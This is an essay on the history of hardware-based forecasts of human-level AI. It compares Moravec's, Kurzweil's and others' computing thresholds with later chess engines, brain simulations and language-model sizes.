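The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the same unit to a much larger audience. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶, the figure Grace (2015) quotes in a review of brain estimates for the research group AI Impacts. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach it by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. He thought the software would take longer, with a machine passing the Turing test by 2029, a date he kept in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

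Kurzweil's 1999 threshold is 200 times Moravec's. At a constant doubling time of 18 months, hardware would reach it 11 years later, but Kurzweil gave nearly the same date as Moravec because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking.

Bostrom's two thresholds, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, cover the range of disagreement over how much computing power matches a brain. He said the lower one is enough only if programmers can imitate groups of a thousand neurons very efficiently, and he thought neuroscience might supply the knowledge to do this by 2004 to 2008. He therefore argued that superhuman AI could arrive in the first third of the century. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ in 2005 and 10¹⁷ in 2018, both within the date ranges he gave, but nobody has yet worked out how to imitate the cortex a thousand neurons at a time.

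Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote on his blog around 2010 that his mean estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was 2028 and that the most likely year was 2025. He has repeated the forecast since, and it now looks strikingly good to people who expect AI to automate its own research soon. But Legg has said he formed this view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's 1999 book, so the closeness of his 2028 to Kurzweil's 2029 is not much evidence for either date.

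### What $1,000 buys

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about computing power and AI, calls the 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate" in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026). The forecast was accurate for the supercomputer. In 2004 Virginia Tech built a machine from 1,100 linked Macintosh computers for about $6 million, and it did over ten trillion operations a second.

The forecast for the personal computer in *Mind Children* was too cautious. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 graphics card from 2017, can do about 1.1 × 10¹³ operations a second, and it arrived 13 years before the forecast date. The RTX 5090 reached the higher threshold of 10¹⁴ in 2025, in the middle of the decade Moravec named. It launched at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money, which doesn't include the rest of the computer.

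Both results depend on counting graphics cards, which do the same operation on many numbers at once. Moravec measured speed with tests of ordinary programs, and general-purpose processors in the same price range are at least ten times slower than the cards. His forecast for memory was less accurate. He expected one megabyte for every MIPS, as in most computers up to then, so a machine to match the brain would have 100 million megabytes. The RTX 5090 has about 32,000 megabytes.

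In 2020, $1,000 spent on graphics cards bought about 4 × 10¹³ operations a second, some 200 times less than Kurzweil had predicted. His date for AI rested on that hardware forecast but has not yet been proved wrong.

Moravec insisted on a $1,000 machine because he thought nobody would waste a $20 million supercomputer on doing what a person can do. Grace found this hard to follow. A $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, and human labour is worth hundreds of times that. She thought someone would build the machine once it cost about a million dollars, which would be a bit over a decade earlier. By her figures, hardware that matched Moravec's estimate for the brain became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009, and by 2015 it cost about $3 an hour. If his estimate was right and hardware was what mattered, she wrote, "we would already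 be in the robot revolution".

With a sensible price, Moravec's threshold would have given a date around 2009, and the forecast would have failed. But in 2009 Moravec himself estimated a home computer's speed at 10,000 MIPS, believed that cost reductions had slowed since 1990, and allowed another 20 or 30 years.

### Insight or luck

Supercomputers reached 10¹³ operations a second in the early 2000s, and nothing like human-level AI followed. Yet the dates Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg gave, from 2028 to about 2040, are close to those that informed people give now. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026) is more sceptical, comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, 20 years away. If today's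 forecasts are right, the old ones were either perceptive or lucky, and comparing running speed with training speed helps to tell which.

The leading developers don't publish the sizes of their newest models, so this example uses LLaMa-3.1-405B, Meta's 2024 model. Running a model of this kind takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. For 405 billion parameters, that is 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At 50 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read, one copy uses about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

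Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each delivering about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in practice, for a combined 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The last row of the table is for a frontier model of 2026 and is based on an assumed training run of 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days. That total is roughly what fivefold yearly growth since LLaMa would give.

| System | FLOP/s | Multiple of Moravec's 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|
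| One copy of LLaMa at talking pace, 3 tokens a second | 2.4 × 10¹² | 0.02 |
| One copy at 50 tokens a second | 4 × 10¹³ | 0.4 |
| The cluster that trained it | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | 66,000 |
| Assumed 2026 training cluster | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 million |

The first two rows support Moravec. LLaMa, which can hold a conversation, write programs and pass for a person in a five-minute chat, runs at a speed within the range of his three estimates. This suggests that he was roughly right about the computing speed needed to run broadly useful AI, at a time when most of his colleagues thought a million operations a second would be enough. It doesn't confirm his figure for the brain, because LLaMa is not a whole mind and can't see or control a body.

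The problem is in the training rows. Meta's cluster was about 160,000 times as fast as one running copy, while Moravec had guessed that factory computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots. If he had applied his $1,000 limit to a machine as fast as Meta's cluster, his forecast would have required another 16 doublings. At 18 months each, these would take 24 years and move the date from the middle of the 2020s to about 2049.

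The price limit was wrong in the opposite direction. At roughly $30,000 a chip, Meta's processors cost about $490 million, or 490,000 times what Moravec allowed. That difference is equivalent to 28 years of improvement in computing power per dollar, so a forecaster who corrected only the budget would have expected the necessary hardware in the late 1990s. Moravec left out both the cost of training and the willingness to pay for it, and the two omissions nearly cancel. The calculation uses one model and round prices, but a twofold change in either the training requirement or the budget would shift the corresponding error by only 18 months.

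He could not have derived that cancellation from anything he knew in 1988 or 1998. He knew that budgets could outweigh the hardware trend, since falling budgets had held AI at 1 MIPS for thirty years, but he didn't expect them to rise again by so much.

Moravec also dated the intermediate stages, which test the unit better than his final date does. In 1998 he expected robots to have the perception and movement skills of a lizard by 2010, and soon afterwards he described machines of that period vacuuming, dusting and taking out the rubbish. He expected mouse-like, monkey-like and finally human-like robots to follow as processors got faster. The computing power for the first stage arrived on schedule, but the robots did not. In November 2026 Erdil was still predicting that within the next year AI would be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. AI could already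 write, program and hold a conversation by then, although Moravec's sequence put those skills near the end.

Moravec thinks things are broadly on track, according to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with him. He admits one large mistake, which was expecting advanced AI to consist of modules that people programmed for particular functions. He was surprised by how quickly neural networks, which develop their abilities from data, came to pass the Turing test.

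## Chess, where computing speed could be tested against playing strength

Chess programmers could measure how much ability a given computing speed produced, which Moravec had to guess. They knew how many positions their machines examined each second, and the machines had ratings on the same scale as human players, so the programmers could plot rating against speed before extrapolating.

That scale is the Elo system, which the World Chess Federation adopted in 1971. It converts the difference d between two players' ratings into an expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

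expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters. In Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a history of the field's measurements, masters start at 2200 and grandmasters at 2500. Garry Kasparov, world champion from 1985 to 2000, peaked at 2851.

A chess program tries each of its possible moves, then each possible reply, and so on, and scores the resulting positions. One move by one side is called a ply. A typical position offers about 38 moves, but programs can skip lines that couldn't change their choice, so searching one ply deeper takes only about six times as much work.

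### Thompson's experiments

Ken Thompson built a chess machine called Belle at Bell Laboratories. In the late 1970s he had it play against versions of itself that differed only in searching one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply version. Under the Elo formula, those scores correspond to rating gaps of 241 and 168 points. Twenty games is a small sample, and if the three-ply version had scored 6 instead of 4, the first gap would have been 147.

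Thompson then ran a larger series, with search depths from four to nine plies. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) summarises the result as a gain of about 200 rating points per extra ply between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. If each extra ply takes six times as much work, 200 points per ply is about 77 points for each doubling of speed.

Doubling the search does add fewer rating points at higher ratings. In a similar test on Houdini 3, a much stronger program from 2012, doubling the search from 8,000 to 16,000 positions added 237 points, while doubling it from about two million to four million added 79.

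### Forecasts from the curve

Before anyone had such measurements, predictions about chess were mostly opinion. The international master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. As late as 1984, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

Thompson roughly calculated in the early 1980s that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would be good enough to compete for the world title, though it might not win. He knew that the gains in playing strength from deeper search had to shrink eventually, but he couldn't tell at what depth.

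Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who built Deep Thought, made a more ambitious forecast in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second and played at a rating of just over 2600. They planned a successor that would examine a billion, about 1,300 times as many, and so search four plies deeper. At 200 points per ply, the new machine would reach 3400, some 500 points above Kasparov's record on the scale they used. They thought it might beat him as soon as 1992. Kasparov conceded that it might defeat most grandmasters, but not Karpov or himself.

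The same year, Hans Berliner, who built a rival machine called Hitech, concluded the opposite from his own self-play experiments. He and his co-authors wrote that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Murray Campbell was an author of both papers.

In *A Formula for Intelligence*, Ray Kurzweil (1992) extrapolated chess ratings rather than computing speed. He observed that computers had been gaining 45 points a year and were rated about 2600, while the world champion was rated 2800. He said only that computers would overtake everyone in "a matter of a few years", but at that rate they would close the gap in 4.4 years, in early 1997.

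Deep Blue, which Hsu and Campbell later built at IBM, lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. Its 480 chess chips could each examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, or about a billion in total, but together they averaged 200 million.

The straight-line forecast greatly overestimated how much speed would improve play. Deep Thought was about 300 points behind Kasparov. At 200 points per ply, it should have needed only 15 times its speed, or about 11 million positions a second, to catch up. Deep Blue was 18 times faster than that and only narrowly won. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, an 18-fold error in the required speed shifts the forecast date by about six years.

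Even this overstates the effect of speed, because Deep Blue also had more chess knowledge built in. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, called speed secondary in the design, and the designers put more effort into fitting chess knowledge onto the chip.

Thompson's rough guess fits the evidence better, since Moravec's own chart puts Deep Blue at 13 plies. Kurzweil's numbers were the most accurate. His figure of 45 points a year already included whatever programmers were contributing, so he didn't need to know how much a faster computer would improve play.

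### Deep Blue and Kasparov's brain

Moravec saw the match as support for the brain estimate he had scaled up from the retina. He rated Deep Blue's chess chips as equal to a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of the 100 million MIPS he allowed for a brain. (On other tasks, Deep Blue ran at only about 1,000 MIPS.) If Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, the two should play about equally well, as they did in the match.

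Nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. Moravec found an efficiency of one-thirtieth plausible, but a brain estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second would have implied about 1/33,000, and the match result doesn't rule that out. In his own paper, he puts a person's general calculating ability below a millionth of a MIPS, an efficiency of less than one part in a hundred trillion. The brain's efficiency at chess could fall anywhere between its efficiency at arithmetic and its efficiency at seeing.

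In *ROBOT*, the book version of the argument, Moravec (1998) added that "hardly anyone else" could use a brain so efficiently for chess. That makes the problem worse. The program MacHack-6 played as well as an average tournament player in 1966, when AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS. By the same reasoning, the average player's efficiency would be one in a hundred million, although that player's brain is about as big as Kasparov's.

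The argument would still have failed if even the best possible chess program had needed a billion MIPS to match Kasparov, because a brain of 100 million MIPS would then have been too small. The match could therefore set a minimum for the brain's computing power, but that minimum falls whenever someone writes a more efficient program.

It is also uncertain how evenly matched the two players were. After the match, Levy (1997) placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players. Regan used the quality of the moves to estimate ratings of 2850 for Deep Blue and 2585 for Kasparov, with margins of 190 and 260 points, so Kasparov may simply have played badly.

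### The share that came from software

Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades and that hardware could account for roughly half, though she called the estimates very noisy. The noise comes mainly from uncertainty about what a doubling of speed is worth. This is what three of the figures she collected would imply if speed doubled every 18 months:

| Evidence | Points per doubling of speed | Hardware's share of 50 points a year |
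|---|---|---|
| Belle against itself, ratings of 1400 to 2000 | 77 | 103% |
| Rule of thumb from chess forums | 60 | 80% |
| A rating list's change of computers in 2008 | 0 to 30 | 0 to 40% |

The last row comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* explains that the association rates programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. When the association moved to faster computers, the average program's rating rose by 120 points. Grace attributed most of that gain to extra processor cores and a 64-bit operating system, leaving at most 30 points for the doubling of processor speed.

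The first row can't be right for the whole period, because it attributes none of the improvement to better programming. Grace compared two versions of the program Rybka on equivalent hardware and found the later one about 200 points stronger than the 2006 version. Regan describes a test in which a current program on a smartphone decisively beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times as fast. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites studies from across computer science in which better algorithms also contributed about as much as better hardware.

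### A champion on a 1994 desktop

If software improves, the computing speed needed to beat Kasparov should fall. Hippke (2020) measured how much it fell in *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong. To imitate slower computers, he limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a leading program released in 2016, could search in a game. He then simulated 10,000 matches against other slowed-down copies and a series of older programs, and used old benchmarks to convert the search limits into MIPS and the MIPS into years.

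At about 100,000 MIPS, the program's rating was around 3400. At 68 MIPS, its rating fell to 2850, the same as Kasparov's. The 100-megahertz Intel 486, an ordinary desktop chip introduced in 1994, runs at 70 MIPS. A home computer with later software could therefore have matched the champion three years before IBM's supercomputer did.

The date is uncertain. Hippke estimated the error in his computing figures at below 50% and the error in the dates at up to two years. But in one passage he says Stockfish falls below 3000 at a few thousand MIPS, and in another that it holds about 3000 on half the power of a Pentium 200, which is at most a few hundred MIPS. This tenfold discrepancy shifts the date by five years. He also left the memory unchanged, which overstates how well the old machines would have played. In a 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, he put Stockfish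 at about 3000 on a 300-megahertz Pentium II, a common PC in the year of the match. The conclusion that nobody needed a supercomputer in 1997 is therefore more secure than the exact year.

A programmer in 1994 also could not have simply written Stockfish, because its developers tuned it through huge numbers of test games on much faster computers. In 1976, Moravec and McCarthy likewise missed that finding a program can take much more computing than running it.

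In 2003 the program Deep Junior, running on a computer capable of about 15,000 MIPS, drew a six-game match with Kasparov. That computer's speed was between those of the supercomputer and the 486.

| Program | Year | MIPS needed to match Kasparov | Fraction of Moravec's brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 3,000,000 | 1/30 |
| Deep Junior | 2003 | 15,000 | 1/6,700 |
| Stockfish 8 | 2016 | 68 | 1/1,500,000 |

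The first row depends on Moravec's conversion from special chips to MIPS, so the other two are fairer to compare. Between them, the threshold fell 220-fold in 13 years, halving every 20 months. With hardware doubling every 18 months, the gap would close nearly twice as fast as it would through hardware gains alone, which fits Grace's even split between hardware and software. A forecaster in 2003 who considered only chip improvements would have predicted much too late a date for a cheap, slow device to play like Kasparov.

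The last row also undermines Moravec's argument about the brain. If Kasparov's brain played chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, then 68 MIPS for his chess implies about 2,000 MIPS for his whole brain, the equivalent of two retinas.

Hippke doubted that the threshold would keep falling at this rate. The newer software already had a smaller advantage on 386-era machines, the generation before the 486, and he guessed that the total saving would stay below a factor of a thousand.

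### What chess had that general AI lacked

Speed was a usable unit in chess because programmers were trying to do one thing, and the human target had a rating on the same scale as the machines. They could see that Deep Thought was 300 points short. Moravec had no number for how far a robot of 1988 was from a person, and no agreed test would have supplied one. (Even the Elo scale gets shaky above the human range. Programs there mostly play one another, and Regan counts only a few hundred serious games between people and computers in forty years.)

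The method was also stable. Belle, Deep Blue and Stockfish 8 all search a tree of moves and score the positions at the end, so measurements on one machine gave some indication of how strong the next would be. They were less informative than Hsu's team hoped because the gain per ply shrank, but it shrank gradually, and Thompson had already seen the decline begin. These programs also needed little training compared with a neural network, so the speed of the machine that played the game measured most of the relevant computing. Forecasts of general AI, by contrast, had to assume a method that didn't exist yet. The method that eventually worked, training large neural networks, needed far more computing to produce a system than to run it.

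The relation between computing speed and playing strength did not hold for Go. In the same 1992 essay in which he predicted that computers would overtake the world chess champion within a few years, Kurzweil warned that searching moves and replies did not work well for Go. He thought Go needed pattern recognition and suggested neural networks. By Grace's figures, Go programs improved by about one stone of handicap a year for three decades, but none beat a top professional in an even match until AlphaGo did in 2016. AlphaGo relied on neural networks to choose moves and judge positions.

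## Simulated neurons and synapses, 1990 to 2025

Good's 1965 plan to build a mind from billions of artificial neurons needed far more hardware than anyone had. By the 1990s computers were fast enough for researchers to try, and several set targets in neurons or synapses, using the human brain's totals as the threshold.

### Counting a brain's cells

For years, textbooks put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) reports that published estimates ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, then settled on 100 billion around 1991 with no clear study to support that figure.

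In 2009, Azevedo and colleagues replaced the earlier estimate of the number of neurons in the human brain with 86 billion. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes the method they used. Researchers dissolve brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, shake the liquid to spread them evenly, and count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope. They then stain for a protein that most neurons carry to find what share of the nuclei came from neurons.

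The figure of 86 billion neurons is an average over four men's brains. Goriely calculates that, with so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 73 to 99 billion. Another group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference.

This dispute hardly matters for forecasting. If computing power doubles every 18 months, replacing 100 billion neurons with 86 billion brings a forecast date forward by four months, and going from the low end of the range, 61 billion, to the high end, 99 billion, delays it by about a year.

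Synapse totals are less certain. Researchers multiply the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron. *On human nanoscale synaptome* then halves the product, because each synapse joins two neurons. Halving is correct only if the average includes both the synapses where a neuron receives signals and those where it sends them. Published totals range from 6 × 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, a 17-fold difference that shifts a forecast date by about six years.

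### Elephants and whales

The total number of neurons in a brain is a poor measure of ability, since elephants have more neurons than people but are not more capable overall. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014). But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The rest of the elephant's brain had about 6 billion, while the human cortex alone has about 16 billion.

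Counting only cortical neurons ranks humans above elephants, but not above all whales. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. They sampled thin slices of tissue, while the human figure came from dissolved tissue, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the error would have to be more than twofold for humans to have more.

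The count doesn't rank people by capability either. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the human cortex, and in each the highest individual count was at least about twice the lowest.

### De Garis's billion neurons

In 1993 Hugo de Garis, a researcher at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto, set out to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. He planned to evolve its circuits instead of designing them. A program would generate many candidate modules of about 1,000 neurons, keep the best, mutate them and repeat.

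The computer built for the project had room for about 65,000 modules, or 75 million neurons. De Garis wanted it to control a robot kitten in real time, but it never did. Its capacity was a thirteenth of the target, though still about 80 times the number of neurons in a honey bee. The main difficulty was that people had to specify what each module should do and how to connect them all, and more neurons would not have removed it. At ten modules a day, one person would have needed almost 18 years.

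### Sandberg and Bostrom's table

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and building a software copy that behaves like the original. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) thought this goal was easier to forecast than AI, which had no "clear metric of how far we are from success". They listed eleven levels of biological detail, estimated the computing power an emulation would need at eight of them, and extended the hardware trend to find the earliest date for each.

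At the level they call electrophysiology, a model divides each neuron into compartments and tracks the voltages and currents in each one:

10¹⁵ compartments × 1,000 FLOP per step × 10,000 steps a second = 10²² FLOP/s

The table gives six of their levels. They used growth rates of a factor of ten every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers.

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s needed | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computers, $1 million |
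|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Each neuron's spikes | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each neuron's parts | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| The above, plus small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| The above, plus proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| Every single molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

Every row uses the same number of neurons, and every column applies a single growth rate. The dates still differ by a century or more because the forecaster has to decide which functions of a neuron need to be copied. Sandberg and Bostrom polled the experts at a workshop in Oxford, and most thought the necessary level of detail lay between the second row and the fourth. Those rows are seven orders of magnitude apart, a difference of 25 years on the faster trend and 45 on the slower one.

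For spiking neurons, Sandberg and Bostrom give a total of 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, but the figures they list (10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOP each and 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10¹⁹. Correcting the total would move that row's dates to about 2023 and 2048. They also label the supercomputer column "$1 million", but it starts from Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, which cost about $100 million.

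The supercomputer column was a good forecast for the world's fastest computer. Oak Ridge's Frontier passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022, three years later than forecast. The other column looks too cautious if graphics cards count. In 2025, $1 million bought 500 RTX 5090 cards with a combined 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Even at the slow growth rate, $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s around 2033 instead of 2042.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if modeling the brain at the electrical level is detailed enough. Under their slower trend, only a buyer with $1 billion would have the hardware by then, in 2049. They also said that computing power was one of several requirements. Emulation requires scanning the brain and turning the images into a working model, and the table includes no date for either step.

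### IBM's cat and Markram's ten years

In November 2009, a team led by Dharmendra Modha at IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. The largest version had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses, according to his blog, *Archives for 2009* (Modha, 2009). It ran between 83 and 1,000 times slower than real time on 147,456 processors. A stimulus spread through the simulated layers much as it does in living tissue, and the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as a sleeping brain does. Modha acknowledged that the simulation could not do what a cat does, such as chase a rat.

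Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* gave the whole brain 20 billion neurons, which is roughly the number in the cortex alone. The whole brain has about 86 billion, so IBM had simulated about 2% of them.

In an open letter, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who ran the rival Blue Brain project, called the announcement a hoax. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) defended the announcement as an achievement in computer science, but noted that nobody had yet simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water.

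IBM's synapse count had grown 166-fold in three years, partly because the team accepted slower runs. Anyone who extrapolated that growth in 2009 would have expected 10¹⁴ synapses, about the human number, in 2011. In November 2012, Wong, Preissl and colleagues reported a simulation with 1.37 × 10¹⁴ synapses in *10¹⁴*, so the forecast would have been nearly right. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so each test of half a second of simulated activity took about 13 minutes.

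IBM's simulation also had 530 billion neurons, enough for six human brains, but only about 260 synapses per neuron, compared with over a thousand in a human brain. It therefore matched one human brain when measured by synapses and six when measured by neurons. Wong and colleagues were testing a design for a new kind of chip, and they said the result was not a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain. Their funder, the US military research agency DARPA, had set 10¹⁴ synapses as the programme's goal.

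Modha had also predicted that a human-scale simulation might run in near real time by 2019, given a computer with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but a computer that fast did not arrive until 2022.

Markram made a bolder forecast in a talk in Oxford in July 2009, when he said that a human brain could be built within ten years. He told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted a conscious machine that would talk back to him and search the internet by itself. In 2013 the European Commission backed his Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists threatened to boycott the project in 2014, partly because they thought a whole-brain simulation was premature, and Markram lost control of it the following year.

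The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain, after spending about €600 million. It did produce a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared research platform called EBRAINS, two families of brain-inspired computers, and models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons treat epilepsy. The best-known simulation from founder Henry Markram's group, published in 2015, covered about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a small piece of rat cortex. A human brain has about 2.8 million times as many neurons.

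### The newest runs

In November 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and its Japanese partners announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. The simulation had almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions (Dueweke, 2025). One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute (*Simulation of How Brain Works*, 2025).

In 2006 IBM simulated 8 million neurons and 52 billion synapses, running only ten times slower than real time. The Fugaku model, 19 years later, has fewer synapses and runs more slowly relative to real time, but it is more detailed. IBM treated each neuron as a single point, while the Fugaku model represents each one as a branching tree of compartments, which places it one row further down in Sandberg and Bostrom's table.

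The newest run had far more neurons but again modeled each one as a single point. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The model produces the background activity of a resting brain, in a normal version and an epileptic one.

| Year | Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time | What it did |
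|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | IBM, 40% of a mouse cortex | 8 million | 52 billion | 10 | Cortex-like activity |
| 2009 | IBM, cat scale | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | 83 to 1,000 | Spreading responses, sleep-like rhythms |
| 2012 | IBM, DARPA target | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 | Tested a chip design |
| 2025 | Fugaku, mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 | Resting activity |
| 2026 | CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not reported | Resting activity, normal and epileptic |

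CerebroSim has as many neurons as a human brain, but its wiring is based on brain scans that divide the cortex into 18,432 blocks of about 870,000 neurons each. The scans indicate how strongly the blocks connect with one another. Within those constraints, the program draws the individual connections and their strengths at random.

To simulate as many synapses as a human brain has, Feng and colleagues save memory by not storing them. Whenever a neuron fires, the program regenerates its connections from a random-number seed, much as Izhikevich's earlier simulation did. This only works if the connections never change, so the model can't learn, even though learning is the main thing synapses are for. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they thought biologists knew too little about it to set the rules for a whole brain.

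### The roundworm

Knowing how real neurons are connected would help, but it isn't enough either. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of its connections, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand through electron microscope images. The map has about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical links.

Computing power is not the obstacle to simulating a worm. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulation at the electrical level is 10⁷ FLOP/s per synapse, or about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for a worm. A $699 graphics card from 2017 could supply more than 200 times that. They wrote in 2008 that computers were already powerful enough to simulate snails, ants and fruit flies.

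*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how little came of this. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but many of the simulation's electrical properties come from other species because researchers had measured only a few of the worm's own. BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds feedback from the body and surroundings and reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards a target. A real worm also learns which smells go with food, searches for mates and sleeps, and no model does all of that.

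The map shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another or whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. The worm's genes encode over 300 neuropeptides, one type of these chemicals.

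A more charitable explanation for the slow progress is that hardly anyone has tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Work on the fruit fly gives this view some support. Once researchers had mapped the fly's brain, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple model of it with about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and the model correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. CerebroSim has 860,000 times as many neurons and has predicted nothing comparable. Good wiring data matters more than a high neuron count, but almost none exists for the human brain. The largest piece that anyone has imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole.

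### Neuroscience or AI

Many people who run these simulations would object that they were never trying to build AI. The Allen Institute wants to watch how Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy spreads through a network, and Feng and colleagues want to test treatments on a model before trying them on patients. A simulation that can't learn or act may still be useful for these purposes, and it is unfair to mark it down for lacking intelligence.

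The defence fits those two projects well and IBM's less well, since Modha said he aimed to "engineer the mind by reverse engineering the brain", although his simulations were mostly a step towards better chips. It doesn't apply to de Garis or Markram, who promised working artificial brains by specific dates. Sandberg and Bostrom were forecasting emulation rather than AI in general, and they warned that AI built by other means might overtake emulation. By 2025 language models could pass for people in conversation, but nobody had emulated the worm.

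## Parameter counts, 2018 to 2026

Language model developers had their own count, the number of parameters. Each parameter sets the strength of a connection between artificial neurons, so the total was easy to compare with the number of synapses in a brain.

### From 117 million to 175 billion

OpenAI's GPT models learn to predict the next piece of a text. The first had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. All three used much the same design and differed most obviously in size, so size seemed to explain why each wrote noticeably better than the last. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI supported this explanation in 2020, when they found that a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve as the number of parameters rises.

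According to *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, many readers at first thought GPT-3 a colossal waste, since it was over 100 times the size of GPT-2 but had made only moderate gains on benchmarks. Half a year later, researchers were saying they had expected its success. In 2021 Google published a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence one with 1.75 trillion, and *Trillions of Parameters* summed up the mood as "Bigger is better". Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, in *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap*, found that model size had grown ten times faster since 2018 than before. They called this "relevant for forecasting model size and thus AI capabilities", but did not explain how size translates into capabilities.

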